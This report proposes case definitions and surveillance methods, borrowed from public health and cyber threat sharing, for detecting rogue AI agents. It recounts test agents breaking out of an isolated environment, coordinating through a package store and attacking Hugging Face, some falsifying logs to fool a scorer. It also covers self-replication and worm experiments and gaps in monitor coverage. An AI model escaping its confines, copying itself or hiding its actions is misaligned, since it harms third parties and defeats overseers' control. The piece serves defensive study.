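# Disease surveillance and cyber threat sharing as templates for monitoring rogue AI

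## What a rogue AI agent is and what surveillance does

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection, analysis and sharing of health data to act on a threat. Health agencies use it to catch outbreaks while they are still small. Companies and governments similarly share the traces that intruders leave in computer attacks, so that one victim's discovery can protect the next. In both fields, the first signs tend to be scattered and ambiguous, and the people who see them often do not know one another. AI agents running outside anyone's control would probably be discovered in much the same way, so the older systems are worth studying for methods that could be reused.

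### Rogue agents and self-sustaining agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little or no human help. It is built around a language model, whose abilities are stored in a large file of numbers called the weights. Ordinary software, usually called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser and feeds the results back. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

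A rogue AI agent is one acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, whether or not it can keep running without them. For example, an agent that attacks a stranger's server during a test is rogue during the attack, even if it stops when the test ends. A self-sustaining AI agent is a rogue agent that obtains its own computing power and money and keeps itself running without its operator's support, so closing the operator's account would not stop it.

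*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the behavior into four types. Breaking in means gaining access to a system without permission, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means leaving the confines that the operator set. Full escape would mean running somewhere else, beyond the operator's reach, and insider infiltration would mean abusing a trusted position within an organization. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that the first two had already happened and that the other two were hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

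In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. According to the security company Sophos, the search found three break-ins at three real organizations, the earliest in April, and Anthropic then contacted the victims. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a further case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, and some of this activity had hit real people and organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, graded three of the summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would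 Happen Is Happening* (2026) and put all three at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control.

Some specialists object to calling any of this "rogue". One, quoted in Fortune, said Anthropic's agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. Another, in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, blamed careless engineers and warned against reading intent into capability. That warning is fair, but the definition above doesn't depend on motive, just as a hospital can count a cholera case without attributing intent to the bacterium. These incidents count because the people responsible for the agents had not authorized attacks on real companies and, in Anthropic's case, learned of them only afterwards.

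The looser word "escaped" causes more trouble. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four different failures. One was a controlled study with a honeypot, a decoy system that records what an intruder does, so a tally of headlines would have counted an experiment as a real incident.

No self-sustaining agent in the wild had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exist, because hardly anyone is looking systematically, and Anthropic's three break-ins went unreported until the company reviewed its own records.

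### What the replication experiments found

To keep running after its operator stopped supporting it, an agent would need to copy itself to other machines, and researchers have tested this step more than any other. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai built agents from 32 models that anyone can download, told each one to replicate without explaining how, and gave each ten trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent created a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on another device to which it had access. Eleven agents succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

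Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) later described the eleven as copying themselves on prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". In the paper, the figure comes from a direct request to replicate, and the shutdown scenarios are separate follow-up tests. The figure is therefore evidence that the eleven can copy themselves when asked, but little evidence that they are inclined to.

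*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, tested whether agents could break into a vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model running there. The Fudan agents did not have to hack into the second machine. Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task; Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in about seven months. The 33% is for GPT-5.4 and excludes the 46 of 82 runs that it refused; over all its runs, the rate was about 15%. These commercial models installed another model's weights, since their own stay on their developers' servers.

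The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves. After a single prompt, one model small enough to run on a single data-center graphics processor (GPU) copied itself from one machine to the next, across four machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The targets were easy because each had one planted flaw and none of the defenses a real company would have, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, exploitable machines with suitable hardware is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory.

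A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described a laboratory worm, a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses, and did not intervene. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The worm ran an open-weight model on the processors it captured, so additional victims cost its owner nothing and no AI company could have cut it off. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, so the experiment is a poor guide to how hard a malicious version would be to spot.

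In the most recent warning, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report for Anthropic that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Some larger models complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, and if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match them by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, and to be hard to shut down because there is no central point to switch off. Anthropic's advice, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon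 copy themselves in small devices* (2026), was to harden systems and "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

Security experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were unimpressed by the Palisade result, because large models run to hundreds of gigabytes and moving that much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is persuasive for the largest models, but much less so for a small model on a TV box in somebody's living room, where no one is monitoring the network. Some agents would not need to move a model at all. An agent can consist of a few text files of instructions and memories plus access to a model that someone else hosts, and copying those files takes a moment. Such an agent depends on the host, who can see the traffic and close the account.

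None of the Fudan, Palisade or worm experiments required an agent to earn or hold money. The worm stole its computing power instead of paying for it. The results therefore do not show whether an agent could cover its own costs for months.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but the models still need monitoring afterwards, partly because a test measures a model in a particular harness. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind checked their own models for replication skills in 2024 and early 2025, they reported that the models could do only a few of the key sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues used a general-purpose harness and found complete replications in models that ranked lower on public scoreboards. Similarly, earlier evaluators had dismissed models that fit on one GPU as too weak for attacks like the worm's, but Guan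 and colleagues made up most of the deficit by adding software that supplied the technical facts the model lacked. A developer cannot test harnesses that other people have yet to write. With open-weight models, it cannot count on its safety training either, because anyone with the weights can remove it by further tuning.

Behavior is harder to test than ability. After the three break-ins, Anthropic rebuilt the situations as simulations and ran other models through them. Two of these models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. It is unclear whether they would behave well in a real network or would one day mistake one for a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalize.

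Testing can also miss break-ins because they are rare. Three in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If that rate were steady, a test of 1,000 runs would have roughly a 2% chance of producing even one. The runs differed a great deal from one another, so the rate is only a rough guide. Drug trials have a similar problem. A trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so drug regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

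### The surveillance cycle

Surveillance, in the public-health sense, includes acting on what the data show. It is convenient to divide the work into five steps:

1. **Detect.** A person or a sensor notices something unusual.
2. **Verify.** Someone checks whether it is real, and what it is.
3. **Notify.** Those who know tell those who have the power or the duty to act.
4. **Pool.** Analysts combine reports from different places to find the source and the extent.
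5. **Respond.** Doctors treat, companies recall, engineers patch, and their work produces new observations that start the cycle again.

Real events seldom follow this order. In January 1993 a physician in Washington State noticed a cluster of children with kidney failure following bloody diarrhea, and told the state health department. Investigators compared what sick children and their healthy neighbors had eaten, and traced the illness to hamburgers from one restaurant chain. The recall began five days after the physician's call. Health officers in Idaho, Nevada and California also found cases. Some of the California patients had fallen ill weeks before the alarm in Washington, but nobody had connected them to a wider outbreak. Laboratories eventually confirmed more than 500 infections with the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, and four people died. The physician notified the state before anyone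 had verified the outbreak, and the response started before health officers had finished pooling their reports.

In the case of the WannaCry worm of May 2017, the cycle broke at a different point, the response. The worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. Hospital staff detected it only when ransom demands appeared on their screens. Researchers analyzed samples and confirmed that the worm was spreading through a known flaw in Windows. One of them, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, which halted most of the spread, and infected machines that kept contacting it showed defenders where the worm had reached. Microsoft had published a fix in March, and the health service's own technology body had warned hospitals to install it before the attack,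 but too few did.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Detection and verification both rely on tests, and tests make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases it clears. Suppose 10 rogue agents are renting computers from a cloud company that also has 10,000 ordinary customers, and the company's test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

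| | Rogue agents | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 9 | 100 |
| Test raises no alarm | 1 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the test's 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. There are so many ordinary customers that even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. If half the customers had been rogue agents, nearly every alarm from the same test would have been right.

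A second test can remove most of the false alarms among the 109. If it is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will keep about 8 of the 9 rogue agents and only 1 of the 100 ordinary customers. This makes verification a useful step in the cycle, and it is one reason health agencies label a sighting suspected, probable or confirmed. However, the second test adds delay and misses one more rogue agent. The two tests' mistakes are also hard to keep unrelated. If the first flags an ordinary customer for, say, a sudden burst of heavy computing at night, the second may well do the same.

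## How the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents was noticed

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face, which show who saw each warning sign and what they did about it. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. Hugging Face caught the intruding agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI discovered that they were its own a week after the attack ended.

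The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and the agents shared. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these proportions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

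### Warning signs inside OpenAI

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By May 26, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. That day, 46 days before the break-in, agents in an unrelated job wrote files to Hugging Face under other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no link between those files and the July attack.

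An internal team noticed some of this in late May, when it saw several instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not said how the team responded.

On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for machines that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory, a package store, both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. No ExploitGym task called for agents to coordinate through a package store, as the responders had found them doing. Even so, an innocent explanation was probably easy to accept, because agents told to hack are bound to set off hacking alarms.

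The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on July 4, and another alert followed on July 5. This time responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

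According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 alert and were deciding whether to restart the tests did not know about the message board, although the internal team had seen it in May and the June 27 responders had described it. California's early *E. coli* cases in 1993 went unconnected in a similar way.

The repair held for a few hours. Wijk and colleagues date the first of the new runs they reviewed to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached an outside website, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The research model had been in training while the old board existed, so erasing the board may have done little to remove the model's habit of using one.

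### The intrusion and how Hugging Face detected it

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 an agent extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers for the first time. Over the next two days agents ran commands on 41 of the company's data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

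Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere, mainly on a third party's server that they used as a base, and about two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself. The company got much of this record from the agents' logs, which it retrieved from that server while fighting the intrusion.

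Most of the 17,600 actions failed. In a passage reproduced in the blogger skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explains that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and a combination of those signals exposed the break-in.

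The disclosure, dated Thursday, July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13. They had been inside its systems since Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend slowed it down. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also all fell on weekends.

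Hugging Face deserves credit for detecting the attack, but the attack was already fading when the company locked the agents out. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not establish why.

Hugging Face's records were also a poor guide to who was attacking and why. Its timeline describes a single "agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI initially gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They found that the agents attacked mainly to get clues about the automated scorer, which the agents expected to reject answers obtained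 by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

### Commercial models refused to read the evidence

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to examine, so it used AI for the analysis as well. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

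Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

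Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI. The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them access without them, which they called crucial to their work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users only after the attack. A company cannot count on getting such permission during an attack unless it has arranged it beforehand.

### How two investigations became one

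Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when it announced it on July 16. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated and an open-weight model with no safeguards. Neither was right, since the agents came from OpenAI's own test.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates the contact to July 16.

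OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's machines.

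On July 20 responders went through files that the agents had kept in an account at an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. When the two companies compared notes, three things matched:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the attack.
- **Host name.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
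- **Outside account.** The same storage account appeared in both investigations.

Unrelated attackers can use the same stolen credentials, so OpenAI concluded from the first match only that the two incidents might be the same. The host name was stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and the storage account independently supported the link. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognized the host name before OpenAI called. If the companies had exchanged lists of suspicious names and accounts on July 17, they might have found the connection three days earlier.

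OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a separate incident just a day earlier, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Schneier remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A wrong guess about a model's origin could therefore cause further harm while investigators are still comparing evidence.

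OpenAI's continuing review found that, as part of the same attack, agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. These cases had not been publicly reported. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners.

### How long recognition took

The delay depends on which signal starts the clock.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board, about May 26 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | about 55 |
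| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | 23 |
| Alert after the outage, July 5 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | 15 |
| Agents first extract Hugging Face's internal data, July 11 | Hugging Face cuts them off, July 13 | 2 |
| Agents first extract Hugging Face's internal data, July 11 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | 9 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 16 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | 4 |
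| Alert on internal accounts, July 19 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | 1 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | OpenAI announces it, July 21 | 1 |

OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face 23 days after the first security alert on June 27. The nine days from July 11 are a fairer measure of the delay, because the attack happened two weeks after the alert. Staff could still have recognized on June 27 that agents were coordinating and moving beyond their test, and stopping them then might have prevented the attack. Once OpenAI's responders were investigating in earnest, they took about a day to link the agents to the break-in.

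OpenAI acknowledges the missed chances. It wrote in its technical report, published on August 26, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should" have.

### Whether better monitoring would have helped

OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have come by early July 10 at the latest, at least nine days before the alert of July 19.

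This test favors the monitors because OpenAI tuned them during its investigation to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the attack. OpenAI also has not published how many false alarms the current system produces.

OpenAI also checked the safeguards in its products. One of them, auto-review, has a second model examine risky actions before they take place. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The product filters that detect hacking would also have raised an alarm. In the previous section's terms, they are sensitive to this kind of attack, but not specific enough to be much use here. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so the filters would also have flagged agents attempting them honestly.

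Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faults OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers who were running the test. That criticism is fair for July 8 to July 13. On June 27, though, the monitoring worked and the responders largely understood what they saw, but they chose the wrong response. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might well have stopped the June 27 run if someone had graded the alert as severe.

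All of these measures rely on an operator who can see the agents and switch them off. The agents in this case ran on OpenAI's machines and at its expense, so they were not self-sustaining, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the test. OpenAI also held the files that matched Hugging Face's evidence. With a self-sustaining agent, investigators might have only the victim's evidence, and might be able to trace a host name only to a rented server. These agents also weren't trying hard to hide from people. Some falsified parts of their own logs, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. An agent hiding from human investigators could take much longer to find.

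## Case definitions: suspected, probable and confirmed

Before investigators can count rogue agents, they have to agree on what counts as one. Hugging Face described its July attacker as a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Health agencies settle such questions with a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for deciding whether to count a sighting and how certain it is.

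### How health agencies write a definition

*Lesson 1* of an introductory course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines a case by clinical criteria (symptoms, physical signs and laboratory results) and, in an outbreak, by limits on time, place and person. The US definition of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, requires a matching illness and *Listeria* bacteria found in a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. Investigators of a North Carolina outbreak in 2000 kept both criteria but counted only residents of Winston-Salem who fell ill between late October and early January. These limits kept unrelated infections out of the search for the source, which was homemade cheese.

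Some diseases have no laboratory test. Doctors diagnose Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness of unknown cause, from a fever of at least five days, four of five physical signs and the lack of a more reasonable explanation. A link to a known case can also serve as evidence. Under the 1996 US definition of measles, a patient with the typical illness but no test result was a probable case, and became a confirmed one if investigators linked the patient to a confirmed case.

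CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* recommends defining cases early in an outbreak by simple, objective signs, such as sudden fever and cough, and adding laboratory findings later. Early on there may be no test, and a missed patient can infect others. When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread in 2003, CDC's first definition required a fever, a respiratory symptom and either recent travel to an affected area or close contact with a possible patient. CDC added laboratory criteria once scientists had identified the virus. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* reports that CDC also had to keep revising the travel criterion because the list of affected areas kept changing.

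Loose criteria include many people with other illnesses. *Diagnostic Criteria during SARS Outbreak in Hong Kong* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2004) cites an estimate that 54% of the patients who met the criteria at one screening clinic had SARS, with a margin of error from 39% to 69%. Laboratory tests could not replace the criteria, because a first test on a nose or throat sample found the virus in only 60% to 70% of infected patients. A negative result did not rule out SARS, so doctors kept using symptoms and contacts to decide whom to isolate.

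### WHO's definition of COVID-19

WHO's *COVID-19 outbreak toolbox* (2024) contains a mature definition, last revised in July 2022. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

| Tier | Ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Sudden fever and cough, or any three of a longer list of symptoms; or a recent exposure, such as contact with a case; or a severe respiratory infection that needs hospital care; or a positive rapid test without symptoms or exposure |
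| Probable | Symptoms, plus contact with a probable or confirmed case or a link to a cluster; or an otherwise unexplained death after breathing difficulties in an adult with such a contact or link |
| Confirmed | A positive genetic test, such as PCR, with or without symptoms; or a positive rapid test, plus symptoms or exposure |

In COVID-19 surveillance, a nurse who develops a fever and cough is a suspected case. She becomes a probable case if she recently spent 15 minutes within a meter of a confirmed patient, and a confirmed case if she tests positive by PCR.

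The rapid test appears in two tiers because a positive result is less reliable in people without symptoms or exposure. WHO expects these tests to have a specificity of at least 97%, but in this group false alarms could still outnumber real cases, as in the earlier example of the cloud company.

WHO warns doctors not to rely on these definitions alone when treating patients. The tiers are for counting cases, and a doctor can treat a suspected case before anyone confirms it. A cloud company could likewise suspend an account on suspicion.

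*Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries departed from WHO's wording and 36% had no probable tier. This made their totals hard to compare, even when every country counted honestly.

### How a new definition changed China's count

Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, reported 2,097 new cases on February 10, 2020, 1,638 on February 11 and 14,840 on February 12, according to The Straits Times (2020). The jump came from a change in the case definition. Hubei had previously required a positive laboratory test, but it began also counting patients with severe respiratory symptoms and lung damage visible on a CT scan. These patients made up 13,332 of the new cases on February 12. The remaining 1,508 cases were slightly fewer than the previous day's total.

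The jump was partly a backlog because, according to HKU School of Public Health's *Recent media*, some of the added patients had received their diagnoses days or weeks earlier. For consistency, WHO (2020) kept reporting only laboratory-confirmed cases, and it asked China when the other cases had occurred. China dropped the new category on February 19.

The wider definition still gave a count closer to the true number of infections. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the seven versions of the case definition that China issued between January 15 and March 3. China started with narrow criteria and loosened them, the reverse of the usual order. Under the first version, a patient needed a link to Wuhan, the city at the center of the outbreak, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a full genome sequence matching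 the virus. Tsang and colleagues estimate that later revisions multiplied the share of infections that officials detected by 7.1, then 2.8, then 4.2, or roughly 80-fold in all. They also estimate that if China had used the fifth version from the start and had enough tests, it would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by February 20, instead of 55,508.

These estimates come from a model in which each rise in detection results from the change of definition. Laboratories were also expanding their testing, which probably explains some of the rise. Even so, the early undercount was severe. Officials had confirmed 114 patients who fell ill by January 1, compared with an estimated 11,000 infections that would have met the fifth version of the definition.

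The required link to Wuhan did particular damage because it excluded patients infected elsewhere, whose cases would have shown that the requirement was wrong. The case count therefore seemed to confirm that the disease was confined to Wuhan.

Any choice of symptoms involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *Evaluation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Case Definitions* tested several definitions on health workers in Peru. The narrow ones, written for flu-like illness, identified only 20% to 29% of COVID-19 infections, while the broad ones identified 85% to 93%. Of the people who met a broad definition, 26% to 29% were infected. The narrow definitions raised that share only to between 40% and 48%, even though they missed most infections.

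### Confidence levels in cyber attribution

Investigators of computer attacks also grade their certainty, but usually about who was responsible. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out three levels in a 2018 guide to cyber attribution. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for the alternatives. Low confidence means most of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps.

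A case definition for rogue agents would do better to copy the medical checklist than the confidence levels that cyber analysts use. With a checklist, doctors who have the same test result should put a patient in the same tier, and a cloud company and a police force could likewise reach the same answer independently. Cyber analysts can reach different levels of confidence from the same evidence, and outsiders often cannot check their judgments because governments keep some of that evidence secret.

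Security companies give unexplained activity a provisional name, a practice worth borrowing. Mandiant, for example, tracked the intruders behind the 2020 SolarWinds breach as UNC2452, where "UNC" is short for "uncategorized", and merged the label into a known Russian group in 2022. Defenders could pool evidence under the temporary name without first agreeing on a culprit. Analysts can also grade how certain they are of each step in an attack. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a remote-login service as only a plausible way in for one attacker, because the company could not confirm a successful login from its records.

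### An illustrative definition for rogue agents

The following definition is this report's own illustration, and no agency uses it. It has four criteria:

- **Model decisions.** A model, and not a person or a fixed script, chooses what the agent does next.
- **No authorization.** Nobody responsible for the agent authorized what it is doing, or the operator can no longer stop it.
- **Own resources.** The agent obtains computing power or money to keep itself running.
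- **Copying.** The agent sets up a running copy of itself on another machine.

A sighting must meet the criteria on decisions and authorization to count as a rogue agent case. A case can also carry labels for the agent's own resources and for copying, much as US officials label a measles case as imported or local. The resources label is broader than "self-sustaining" because either computing power or money is enough.

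The tiers work as follows:

- **Suspected.** A trace that others can check, such as a log or an account, suggests that a model is making the decisions, and investigators have found no sign of authorization.
- **Probable.** Direct evidence establishes either model decisions or lack of authorization, and indirect evidence supports the other. A link to a confirmed case, such as a shared storage account, counts as indirect evidence.
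- **Confirmed.** Direct evidence establishes both.
- **Not a case.** People approve the agent's steps, or an operator authorized the activity and can still stop it.

Different organizations hold the evidence that would move a sighting up a tier.

| Criterion | Indirect evidence | Direct evidence | Who could supply the direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decisions | Behavior typical of a model | Prompts, logs or the model's written reasoning | Operator, inference provider (a company that sells access to models running on its machines), owner of a captured machine |
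| No authorization | No sign of a person using the account | The agent's original instructions, or a failed attempt to stop it | Operator, police |
| Own resources | Bills paid from an account with no known owner | Payment records that trace the money to the agent's own work or thefts | Cloud company, payment company, cryptocurrency exchange |
| Copying | The same files on several machines | Logs of the agent starting the copy | Cloud company, owners of the machines |

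Lack of authorization will usually be the hardest criterion to establish. The definition requires the agent's instructions themselves, rather than the operator's account of them, because a criminal could blame the agent for a theft and a company might want to play down an accident. If there is no operator left to ask, investigators would need a specimen, meaning the preserved model or its identity, along with its software, memory, instructions and logs. Without a specimen, the case might stay at "probable" indefinitely.

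### Three sightings

The Hugging Face incident would have gone from suspected to confirmed in under a week. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but both of its explanations involved a person misusing a model, so the case would have been suspected. On July 20, the matching host name and storage account linked the agents to OpenAI's test. Nobody had authorized that test to attack a real company, so the case would have become probable. OpenAI had the test's instructions and the agents' reasoning, which could confirm the case. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines at its expense, so neither the "own resources" label nor the "copying" label would apply.

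OpenAI's staff could have recognized a case much earlier, because by June 27 they already knew that models were making the decisions and had found a route out of their test. A written definition would have prompted them to ask whether anyone had authorized that, although it would not have required them to stop the run.

The definition also has to specify what counts as one case. The July attack could be one case, about 700 if each attacking agent counts, or about 1,200 if every participant on the main message board does. An agency that switched from counting incidents to counting attacking agents could report a 700-fold rise even if there were no new attacks. It would be simplest to count each incident with a common cause as one case and record the number of agents separately, as health officers distinguish an outbreak from its patients.

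The cryptomining agent of October 2026 is harder to classify. Symantec, a security company, captured its instructions that summer using a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI model, and published them on October 21. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tool that searches for models that strangers can reach over the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. Its instructions direct the hijacked model to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. The evidence therefore shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not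 that it did any of it to a real victim.

The agent described in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is not a case under the illustrative definition, despite the headline, because people wrote its instructions and chose to let it run without approval. They could presumably stop it by switching off the program that sends those instructions. The classification would change if similar requests kept reaching honeypots after police had seized the operators' servers. If mining income paid for new servers without any person handling it, that would support labelling the agent as having its own resources. Honeypot owners, mining services and the police could supply this evidence.

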